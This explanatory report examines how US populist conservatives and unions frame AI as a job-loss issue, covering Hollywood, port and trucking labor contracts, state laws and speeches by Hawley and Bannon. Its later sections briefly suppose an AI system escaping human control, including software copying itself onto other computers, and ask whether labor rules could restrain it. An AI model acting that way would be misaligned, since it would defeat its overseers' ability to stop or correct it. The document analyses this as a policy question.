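# AI Job Loss as a Political Message on the Populist Right and the Labor Left

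## The job-loss framing and the audiences it reaches

Job-loss framing means presenting the harm of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a loss of paid work, wages or bargaining power. In the United States, two political camps that disagree about most other things use it. Populist conservatives, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and former White House strategist Steve Bannon, warn that technology companies will enrich themselves at the expense of ordinary workers. Unions and their progressive allies, such as the AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation) and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, give much the same warning.

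Other critics of AI worry less about jobs than about people losing control of AI systems and the mass harm that could follow. They disagree over whether the job message helps their cause. It might bring in people who would otherwise never think about the dangers of AI, or it might leave them thinking only about jobs.

### What a frame is

Research on framing usually starts with Entman's *Framing* (1993), which tried to clarify a term that scholars were using loosely. To frame, Entman wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote one understanding of that reality. A complete frame has a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, though many frames have only some of these. In his example, the cold war frame in American news, the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgment was atheistic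 aggression and the remedy was American support for the other side.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one program as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said that 400 people would die under the same program, 22 percent preferred it.

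Entman cautioned that audiences bring their own ideas to any political message, so finding a frame in a speech does not prove that it influenced anyone.

### One layoff, told three ways

In February 2026, Block, a payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Dorsey attributed the cuts to the company's AI tools, which he said let smaller teams do the work.

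Job loss is the obvious way to frame AI as a political issue. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reported the cuts alongside Dorsey's prediction that most companies would make similar changes within a year. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that once a few companies start, competition may push others to follow.

The same article also contains facts that fit a story about corporate power. Block announced the layoffs after its quarterly gross profit had risen 24 percent in a year, to $2.87 billion, and its shares rose nearly 18 percent the next day. The left-leaning site Jezebel paired the firings with the share price in its headline. Others suspected that AI was partly a pretext. According to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026), the stock had lost 76 percent of its value over five years, which put Dorsey under pressure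 to act, although he denied that the company's finances explained the layoffs. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) calls the suspected practice "AI-washing," which means passing off ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress.

A loss-of-control story has to start from something other than the layoffs. It could start from "From Hierarchy to Intelligence", an essay that Dorsey and Roelof Botha, an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia, published some weeks later. Munis (2026) reported that in the essay Dorsey foresaw the extinction of middle management. A speaker worried about control could argue that managers notice when something has gone wrong and can stop it, so a company without them has fewer ways to catch a mistake made by software. This argument is hypothetical and somewhat far-fetched for a payments company. But it hardly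 depends on how many people were laid off, and the worry would be the same if every one of those managers had found a better job.

| Telling | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4,000 people lose their pay | AI tools do work that people did | Workers bear the cost of a change they did not choose | Advance notice, retraining, unemployment benefits |
| Corporate power | Investors gain while staff lose | Owners decide alone how to use AI | Greed, perhaps with AI as the excuse | Taxes, bargaining rights, public ownership |
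| Loss of control | Fewer people can check or reverse what software does | Companies compete to hand decisions over | Recklessness | Limits on AI systems, or a pause in building them |

All three accounts could be accurate at once, but their remedies are much harder to combine. Retraining Block's former staff would not help keep AI systems under human direction, and a pause on more advanced AI would not restore jobs lost to tools companies already have.

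### Displacement, augmentation, control and salience

Displacement means that AI takes over paid work, so fewer people have jobs doing it. Augmentation means that AI makes workers more productive while they keep their jobs. The same tool can lead to either, because the number of jobs equals total output divided by output per worker. If each worker produces a quarter more, a company that sells a quarter more needs the same number of workers, while one whose sales stay flat needs a fifth fewer.

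Displacement is hard to measure at Block. The company cut its staff from 10,000 to 6,000, so it can keep output steady only if each remaining employee produces about two-thirds more or if it was overstaffed before the cuts. Dorsey acknowledged that the cuts were partly a response to overhiring during the pandemic. In *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, the economist Sahm (2026) objected that Block does not represent American business and that Dorsey had other options.

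Loss of control means that AI systems act against or outside human direction in ways that people cannot correct. Union leaders usually mean something different by control. When California's governor signed four labor-backed AI bills in 2026, Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the state's union federation, praised them for ensuring "human control over this technology" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). She was talking about whether software may watch, discipline or replace employees, and who decides, which can be in dispute even when an employer fully controls its AI.

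Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass harm from AI, through either loss of control or deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. It overlaps only partly with loss of control, because a system can escape human control and do limited damage, and misuse can kill many people even when the system works as its user intended.

Salience has two meanings. For Entman, it is how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a text makes a piece of information. In public opinion research, it is how important people rate an issue compared with others, and this is the meaning that matters for elections and legislation. A senator can make layoffs the most prominent part of a speech without raising the salience of AI among voters, who may still care more about prices or health care.

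### The populist right and the labor left

*AI Populism is Coming*, a blog essay from Savage Minds, defines populism as politics that sets ordinary people against an out-of-touch elite. The populist right consists of conservatives who set workers against corporate and technological elites. Its modern American form grew largely out of disputes over trade. Pat Buchanan opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in his campaigns for the Republican nomination in the 1990s, and Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 after promising to renegotiate it. Populist conservatives blamed lost factory jobs far more on foreign competition and immigration than on machines. They turned against big companies later, and mostly against technology companies. Hawley made his name in the Senate partly by attacking those companies, at first over privacy and speech.

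An essay in UnHerd (2026) attributes the appeal of this politics to what followed the factory closures. Unions, apprenticeships and local economies declined too, the essay says, and political leaders told laid-off workers to "learn to code". As Democrats became the party of the professional classes, many workers concluded that nobody in power meant to rebuild what they had lost, and Trump's movement joined their economic grievance to a cultural one. This is one writer's interpretation, and it gives little weight to other reasons these workers voted as they did, but versions of it are common. Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026), an opinion column, warns that a slow response to AI could repeat the "China shock" of the 2000s, when imports displaced workers in manufacturing towns and fed a political backlash that has not subsided.

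The labor left consists of unions and their progressive allies, and unions have been arguing about machines for much longer. Walter Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers from 1946 until his death in 1970, accepted automation in car plants on the condition that workers share the gains. In 1955 his union won a fund from Ford that topped up the unemployment pay of laid-off members. On trade, the unions often sided with Buchanan. The AFL-CIO fought NAFTA in 1993, and Sanders, then in the House, voted against it. They blamed employers who moved production to find cheaper and less unionized labor, while the populist right talked more about bad deals and foreign governments. According to the UnHerd essay, downwardly mobile young people in the cities moved left after the 2008 financial crisis, into Occupy Wall Street and the two Sanders presidential campaigns.

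The populist right and the labor left now use much of the same language. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, Sanders said in a Senate speech in December 2026 that Congress's job was to represent "ordinary Americans, not Big Tech oligarchs", a line Hawley could also have used. Both camps also want companies to have to disclose layoffs caused by AI. In 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make companies and federal agencies report them to the Department of Labor. Starting in July 2027, a California law sponsored by the state's union federation will require employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff.

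The two camps' remedies differ on money and ownership. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Sanders would go further and has introduced legislation for public ownership of AI. Populist conservatives have generally preferred tariffs, limits on immigration and action against particular companies to new taxes or stronger unions. Each camp also faces conflicts within its own party. The UnHerd essay describes Democrats as caught between worker-friendly rhetoric and donors from the industries that drive automation, and Republicans as caught between populist grievance, free-market orthodoxy and courting Big Tech. Savage Minds predicts that some right-wing populists will promise to protect jobs and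 then vote in the interests of the companies that cut them.

AI may also change the audience for warnings about job loss. Earlier automation fell hardest on factory workers, but the current warnings are aimed largely at people with degrees and desk jobs, including the journalists, lawyers and policy staff who shape political debate. Neither the populist right nor the labor left formed around these people, and neither party can count on their support. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff, quoted in Savage Minds, called AI an issue "up for grabs".

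### The gateway claim and the crowding-out claim

The gateway claim is that concern about AI and jobs leads people toward concern about losing control of AI. Its supporters reason, roughly, that people who already distrust what AI companies are doing to workers will more readily come to worry about losing control. The crowding-out claim is that concern about AI and jobs takes attention and policy effort away from catastrophic risk. It builds on Entman's observation that all frames, by calling attention to some aspects of a situation, direct attention away from others.

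An experiment could support the gateway claim if people randomly assigned to see a job-loss message then rated loss of control as more serious, or were more supportive of limits on advanced AI, than people who saw an unrelated message. A survey that followed the same people for years could also support it if worry about jobs tended to come before worry about control. Finding that the same people hold both worries is not enough, since some people are anxious about AI in general.

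A fall in concern about control among people who saw the job message would be strong evidence of crowding out. Legislatures could also provide evidence, if lawmakers who took up AI layoffs dropped bills on catastrophic risk that they would otherwise have pursued. Both claims could be true, because voters might become more worried about control while Congress spends its limited time on layoff reports. The job message may also have no effect on concern about control.

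Sanders's case shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from one person. In the same December speech, he listed jobs among the things AI threatens and said he worried even more about its effect on the future of the human race, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, describes his political plan as centered on human survival and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is unclear whether concern about jobs was his gateway to worrying about extinction. He is a lifelong advocate for labor, but he told the Senate that he was relying on experts, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His speech also isn't evidence of how his audience responded to it.

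### Truth, persuasion and what people conclude

Arguments about job-loss framing often run together whether the message is true, whether it persuades, and what it persuades people of.

Whether the message is true depends on how AI is affecting employment, and even the simplest counts conflict. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded. New York has required employers since 2025 to disclose whether a mass layoff is related to AI, but no notice cited AI in the first year. Both figures depend on the reasons employers choose to give for layoffs.

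The job message's accuracy doesn't determine whether it persuades people, since voters can be won over by an exaggerated warning or bored by an accurate one. People who are persuaded can also draw different conclusions. Two people who hear the same speech about Block may both become convinced that AI threatens their work, but one may want a tariff and the other a ban on superintelligence. The gateway and crowding-out claims are about which conclusions people draw once persuaded, so proof that the job message is accurate or popular doesn't settle either claim.

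Contracts, speeches and bills show what unions and politicians ask for, but not what their audiences believe. Labor-market statistics help test whether the warnings are true, but they lag behind events and make it hard to separate AI from other causes of layoffs. Polls record what people fear and how they rank those fears, though a single poll cannot show that one fear caused another. Written arguments give reasons to expect a gateway or crowding-out effect but don't establish its size. Experiments can isolate a message's effect by randomly assigning who sees it, although participants often read it once and answer minutes later. Case histories follow politicians and coalitions under real political pressure for months or years, but they lack a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise.

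## How unions define AI harm in strikes, contracts and legislation

Union contracts are good evidence of how organized workers define the harm of AI, because a union must strike or give up something else to win each clause. Entertainment unions have bargained over AI repeatedly since 2023, and their contracts have the most detailed language on it. Dockworkers and truck drivers, who worry about automated cranes and vehicles, have made blunter demands.

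### The writers' contract of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. Hyperallergic's *Striking Screenwriters Say No to ChatGPT* reported that the WGA wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts, being used as source material, or being trained on scripts covered by the union's contract. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, rejected these demands and offered annual meetings about new technology instead.

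Two days into the strike, AMPTP (2023) argued that AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed more discussion. It said writers wanted to use the tools without any change to how they earn credit, which was complicated because nobody can copyright AI material. It also considered part of the writers' demand redundant because the existing contract already defined a "writer" as a person.

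The Writers Guild strike lasted 148 days. The agreement that WGA (2023) published has a new Article 72 on generative AI, which works mainly by defining AI as not a writer. Nothing AI produces therefore counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers their fees and credits. Without this definition, a studio could generate a rough screenplay and hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, which is lower than the rate for writing a script.

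In one example in the contract, a studio hands Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts with no assigned material. The AI draft cannot reduce Writer A's credit or disqualify the writer from "separated rights", such as payments for sequels. If Writer B later rewrites Writer A's version, the ordinary rewrite minimum applies.

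The contract also requires the studio to tell a writer when material it supplies came from AI. The studio cannot make a writer use a program like ChatGPT to write, though it can require tools for other purposes, such as checking for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent.

Studios can still generate scripts with AI under the deal, although Fortune (2023) summarized it as meaning that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material. The contract article removes most of the savings from using such a script to underpay a writer, and it forbids studios to publish AI text as a way around the rule.

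The guild did not get the ban on AI training it had sought. Article 72 instead states that the law is unsettled and that writers may still argue that training AI on their scripts violates rights they have kept. The studios had offered annual meetings, but the contract provides for meetings at least twice a year, at the guild's request and under confidentiality agreements.

### Consent and pay for digital replicas

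SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors, broadcasters and other performers, struck the same studios for 118 days in 2023. It concentrated on "digital replicas", computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness, because a studio with a good enough scan of an actor may not need to hire the actor again.

SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out rules for scanning actors and using their digital replicas. Before scanning an actor, a producer must give 48 hours' notice and obtain consent in a statement that the actor signs or initials separately. To use the replica in the same film, the producer generally has to describe the intended use and obtain consent, unless the result stays substantially as performed or scripted. The producer then pays the actor for the number of days the work would have taken in person, which the producer estimates in good faith using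 objective criteria.

A producer owes nothing extra, however, when the replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed in person, or when the actor works under Schedule F, a category for film actors on large flat fees. To use the replica in a different film, the producer must get new consent and bargain separately, usually at the time of use. Consent remains valid after the actor's death unless the actor limited it.

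A producer can also build a replica without the actor's participation, such as from old footage. The 2023 contract required consent for these "independently created" replicas but set no minimum price. Its weakest rules covered "synthetic performers", fully artificial characters that resemble no identifiable person. A producer who used one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any".

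That last clause divided the union's members. According to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023), Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the negotiations, attacked it for accepting synthetic performers and digital doubles at all. In the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), the union's leaders replied that without any contract language, a union has nothing to build on.

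Consent rules also protect actors less than they seem to. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, says "the short answer is yes" on whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who declined a scan. The union explained that producers had already made scanning a condition of work, and that the new rule at least gave actors time to decide whether they wanted the job. Extras, unlike famous actors, usually cannot refuse a scan and keep the role.

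### The video-game strike

Video game performers have a separate contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, and its AI terms took longer to win. They struck on July 26, 2024, after more than 18 months of talks. SAG-AFTRA accused the companies of answering its proposals on consent, pay and transparency with "loophole-filled language". In SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*, Sarah Elmaleh, who chaired the union's negotiating committee, accused employers of "flagrant exploitation".

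The employers also had a practical objection. According to SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025), they claimed to lose track of performances while developing a game, except for voice work and visual performances in cinematic scenes. A company that doesn't know whose movements were used for which character cannot easily pay performers when it reuses them. The union answered that companies had to explain how they would track performances, because payment depended on it. It also cited the publishers that had signed its interim terms during the strike, covering more than 80 games by one count, as proof that the terms were workable.

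The strike ended in June 2025, and members ratified the contract the next month with 95.04 percent in favor, according to The Beat. GamesBeat reported that the contract added to the film model by setting minimum rates for digital replicas and requiring payments when a company reuses a visual performance in another game. The rate rises to 7.5 times the union minimum when a replica generates speech in real time, as when a chatbot in a game talks in an actor's voice. Presumably the rate is so high because a chatbot can keep producing new lines indefinitely without further recording sessions.

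Companies must also describe the work before they obtain consent. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* lists the required disclosures, including the genre, the size of the role, and whether it includes sexual content, violence or slurs. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to generating new material, but they lose this right once a company has built the replica into a game for real-time generation.

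The union secured minimum pay for replicas made with the performer's involvement. Pay for replicas made without it, which may be easier to make, is negotiable except in real-time use. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, expected these negotiable rates to draw more producers toward AI tools.

### What the 2026 film and television contracts changed

The writers' second negotiation over AI added one paragraph to their contract, which runs to May 2030 (WGA, 2026). Studios must now notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system open to the public. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

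A studio owes this notice only when it is paid for the license and the AI developer is not affiliated with it. A studio that trains its own system owes no notice under this clause, and neither does one that licenses scripts to a sister company. Writers gain no veto over the license and no guaranteed share of the payment. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers", which could be misread as a right to payment. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, more accurately described the guild's approach as one of transparency, notice and monitoring.

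AI training remains the guild's main political issue. Of the 11 policy actions in its guide, at least eight concern copyright or the use of writers' work to train AI, including briefs supporting The New York Times in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. The guild wants the studios as allies because they own most of the scripts. In December 2024 it wrote to seven studio chiefs asking them to stop the theft of writers' work. Henerson (2026), in the guild's magazine, reported a renewed call for studios to "come off the sidelines".

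The actors won more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) goes through a contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and much of it closes gaps in the 2023 terms:

- A replica made from ordinary footage, with no scan, now gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- "As scripted" refers only to a script the performer received by the time the scene was shot. A producer can no longer write a new script afterward and claim that an alteration matches it.
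- Replicas made independently of the production now carry a minimum rate and residuals, the payments performers receive when a production is shown again.
- From July 2027, dubbing a performance into another language with a replica requires consent. The 2023 contract had allowed it without.
- Producers cannot use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.
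- Producers must limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized copying.

Producers also cannot use performers' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security systems such as door locks. Like the writers, the actors won the right to be notified when a producer licenses their work for AI training, but no guarantee that they will be paid for it.

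SAG-AFTRA had hoped to charge producers who used a fully artificial actor roughly what a human would have earned, with the money going to a union fund. People called the expected proposal the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress notorious in the industry. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because the studios regarded synthetic performers as hypothetical and did not want contract terms for technology they had no record of using.

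Under the compromise, producers declare that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must also show that it offers more than a digital replica of a real actor would. This is harder to show, because the two technologies can do much the same things and producers have to pay an actor only when they use a replica. If the parties disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages above what a human would have earned.

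Neither side defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that this helps the union because producers can't predict how an arbitrator will rule, and arbitration could delay a shoot for about a month. That risk may deter a studio with a fixed schedule, but it is less reassuring over a four-year term if the first arbitrator reads the phrase broadly. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily.

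### Cranes and trucks

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, asked employers to keep automated machinery out of ports. In June 2024 it called off talks after learning that a terminal operator was using an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, to process trucks without union labor. It struck for three days that October and returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, but the dispute over automation remained unresolved.

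The union's 2018 contract already prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The new dispute was about semi-automated cranes, which stack containers largely by themselves while a person handles part of the lift remotely. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, objected that some ports had used such cranes for nearly two decades and that restricting them would hold back ports that needed to move more cargo on limited land. Union leaders replied that a crane that needed a person for only the last few feet was nearly fully automated. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union.

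The January 2025 settlement kept the prohibition on full automation. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment, but they must add union jobs when they add cranes. Almost 99 percent of voting members approved the settlement. The union, whose members can stop a large share of the country's imports, protected the number of jobs more firmly than any of the Hollywood contracts did.

The Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, have mostly pursued the same goal through legislatures. In 2023 California lawmakers passed AB 316, a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a trained human operator aboard any autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds on public roads. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary, saying the state's motor vehicle department already had the authority to regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The union has also supported human-operator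 bills in other states, including Massachusetts.

Autonomous-vehicle companies argue that software does not get drunk, tired or distracted, so requiring a human adds cost without adding safety. The Teamsters answer that a loaded truck at highway speed leaves no margin for a software fault, and that someone has to deal with breakdowns, bad weather and police. The union argues for both safety and jobs, and it is difficult to tell which argument persuades legislators.

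### From contracts to statutes

Contracts cover only members, and unions have asked legislatures to extend similar rules to everyone else. One example is California's AB 2602, a SAG-AFTRA priority that Newsom signed in September 2024. Under the law, a contract term that lets a company replace a person's work with a digital replica is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person.

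The AFL-CIO launched its national program, the Workers First Initiative on AI, in October 2025. It calls for stronger bargaining rights, guardrails on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, job training, transparency, civil rights protections and conditions on what governments buy. It also asks for workers to have a voice in AI research and development, an earlier stage than the contracts address. The federation had already sought this through a partnership with Microsoft, formed in December 2023, to bring workers' views to the company's developers.

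In California the unions' main bill was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by state senator Jerry McNerney. The version that reached the governor in 2025 would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to look at other evidence too. Employers would also have had to give workers written notice, generally 30 days before introducing a system, and let them request the data about them that the system had used.

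The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He accepted that automated decisions could harm workers but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools. McNerney and the unions countered that workers had no adequate safeguard against wrongly losing their livelihoods to an automated decision. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed a law that prohibits employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

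The demand that employers disclose AI-related layoffs has also become law in New York and soon will in California. Employers can reasonably object that a layoff rarely has a single cause. No company filed an AI-related notice in New York's first year, which suggests that companies can easily avoid naming AI as a cause.

### Six kinds of demand

These demands fall into six kinds. The right-hand column considers what each would do if an AI system began acting outside human direction.

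| Demand | Examples | Effect on a system outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Disclosing AI-written material to writers; 48 hours before a scan; AI-related layoffs | Might reveal where companies use AI, but restrains nothing |
| Consent | Digital replicas; dubbing from 2027 | None, unless the owner can still switch the system off |
| Pay | Full screenplay fee for reworking an AI draft; 7.5 times the minimum for real-time speech | None directly; makes some uses less attractive |
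| Human decision | Ban on AI-only firing; human operators in trucks | Some, where the person can physically intervene |
| Limits on surveillance | Restrictions on fingerprints and iris scans | Little; reduces the personal data a system can reach |
| Outright bans | Fully automated port terminals; replicas used against strikers | Some, by keeping machines out of particular jobs |

Almost everything in the table concerns what an employer does with AI. The exceptions are the training notices, which concern what goes into a model, and the AFL-CIO's wish for a voice in research. None of the contract clauses limits how capable a model can become, how its developer tests it or when it can be released.

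Unions may still care about those questions. American labor law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, and a film studio could not promise anything about the design of a model it licenses from another company. Some unions have also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which covers issues well beyond the workplace.

The contracts also do not show what workers in general think. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the unions in these disputes had unusual leverage because they had famous members or controlled a port. Ratification votes do not measure members' views on AI well, because members vote on the whole contract, including raises. In 2023, 78 percent of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved the film contract, but only about 38 percent of those eligible voted. Call-center staff and junior office workers, whose jobs are often cited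 in warnings about AI, barely appear in this record.

### Would any of them restrain a system that escaped control?

Most of these rules work by making companies pay when they break them. An arbitrator can order a studio to compensate an actor, and that prospect makes the studio more careful. The same incentive could discourage some reckless uses of AI, but only if the company is able to comply. If it has lost control of a system, ordering it to pay does not restore that control.

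A performer who withdraws consent during a strike relies on the employer to stop generating the voice. Under the video-game contract, performers give up the right to withdraw consent for replicas already built into a game for real-time use. This is a sensible commercial exception, since a publisher would not want to patch a finished game during every strike. But it would be a bad model for controlling AI, because it removes the power to withdraw consent when withdrawing it becomes inconvenient.

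A human operator in a truck can brake or steer if the software fails, provided that the controls work independently of the software. Keeping people at the cranes has a similar benefit, and both rules preserve a workforce that can do the job manually if the machines have to be shut off. But a driver can stop only one truck, not software that has copied itself onto computers elsewhere. The ban on AI-only firing covers a single kind of decision, and its value depends on whether the human reviewer has the time and information to reject the AI's recommendation.

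The contract's duty to secure actors' digital replicas limits access to people with a business reason and requires efforts to prevent copying. An AI developer would need much the same precautions to keep a dangerous model from being stolen. A union could ask an AI company to apply them to its models, but it would need members at the company to bargain for, and few of the people who build frontier AI belong to a union.

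## Populist-right warnings about jobs and the Trump administration's answer

In June 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley endorsed the Teamsters' demands at the union's convention. According to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), he said Congress should stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers and that workers needed rights over AI in the workplace. He accused "AI cheerleaders" of wanting to "replace every job they can with an algorithm". A union spokeswoman reported "rousing applause", but the delegates' reaction doesn't show what Republican voters think.

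The White House, though held by Hawley's party, has mostly taken the opposite position. Since early 2025, Vice President JD Vance and other officials have argued that AI will make American workers more productive and better paid. In January 2026, a White House correspondent said on Steve Bannon's program that four coalitions were competing for President Trump's attention on AI (Perrotta 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted to speed up development, and the other three opposed it. According to The Daily Signal, the populist coalition focused on protecting jobs and rebuilding manufacturing.

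### Hawley on work and liberty

Hawley made his fullest case on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual meeting of the nationalist right. Earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Hawley spoke about AI, beginning with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who sought a plant that would keep him young forever.

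Hawley compared Silicon Valley's leaders to Gilgamesh. He said many of them believe in transhumanism, the idea that technology should carry people beyond the limits of the body, including death. He argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man", and that transhumanists have no place for people who live by physical labor, such as farmers and construction workers. He said the technology of the past twenty years had transferred power from the public to the tech companies, and that AI would complete the transfer by putting millions out of work.

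Hawley considers job loss a political harm as well as an economic one. A man without work, he said, cannot support a wife or children or enjoy any independence, and so "is not free". He grounded this in Genesis, where God gives Adam and Eve work to do. By this reasoning, a government check would not make up for a lost job even if it matched the lost wages. This is one reason his remedies differ from those of progressives who would tax AI companies and share out the money.

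His remedies go well beyond anything the Hollywood unions won. He said that most jobs should be reserved for humans, and that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He also said companies should have to report each time they replace a worker with a machine. He wanted Americans to own the data that AI companies train on and states to remain free to pass their own AI laws.

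The speech is weaker on the facts about job losses. Hawley counted 3.5 million truckers and said that self-driving vehicles would put them out of work "near instantly", along with an even larger number of ride-hailing, taxi and delivery drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks, and totals near 3.5 million generally include drivers of lighter delivery vehicles. Even if the software were already available, companies would need years to replace their fleets. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors rapid economic growth, ridiculed the speech for the idea that AI is mostly a transhumanist plot to displace working people.

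In the speech, Hawley warned that a few people will use AI to rule over everyone else, which assumes that the machines do what those people want. He did not mention loss of control over AI. He called for the government to inspect all frontier AI systems, but his stated purpose was to learn what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy". A bill he introduced later that month goes further and covers systems that escape human control. *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025), his office's press release, includes excerpts on white-collar job losses and on chatbots and children, but not the inspection proposal.

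A user reposted the speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers study catastrophic risk. One commenter suggested that alliances with people like Hawley could slow reckless AI development, even though he might be less concerned about extinction than the forum's readers.

### Bannon, Carlson, Greene and the free-market right

Bannon warns about a different group, young white-collar workers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, also quoted Bannon, who expected AI to "eviscerate" administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30 and to become a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. On his program, *War Room*, he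 predicted mass unemployment unless the country acted early.

Charlie Kirk, the late conservative activist, agreed that job loss would be a top issue in 2028. In Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), he predicted that people who work with their hands would probably be spared, while white-collar workers, who had increasingly voted for Democrats, would be the first victims. Kirk saw some justice in this, since elites had been "smug about their economic security" for decades. Three months later, Hawley used the same forecast about office workers but extended it to truckers, factory hands and fast-food workers, about whom Amodei had predicted nothing. This made the forecast more useful to Hawley because it now included the people his party claims to represent.

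Bannon links job loss to loss of control more readily than Hawley does. After Amodei's interview, he told his audience that AI might have "tremendous upside" but had to be reviewed and thought through before it "spins out of control". The phrase could refer to the machines or to their effect on society. At other times he means the companies. In November 2025 he said of the industry's leaders, "These people are out of control," and added that he wouldn't trust them to do anything, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025). But his concern extends to AI itself, since in October 2025 he joined people from the left in signing a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

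Bannon has warned that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI could destroy Trump's presidency and unite left and right against him, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, which relayed an Axios report.

Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, was making the argument about work and family years before ChatGPT. In 2018 he told the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro that if he were president he would ban driverless trucks, because driving was the most common job for men with only a high school education and eliminating it would do too much social harm. Shapiro gave the free-market answer that government shouldn't hold back a better technology to preserve jobs. In a Fox monologue two months later, Carlson argued that when men's wages fall, fewer people marry and more children grow up without two parents. He was describing the decline of manufacturing, but the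 reasoning applies to any technology that lowers men's pay.

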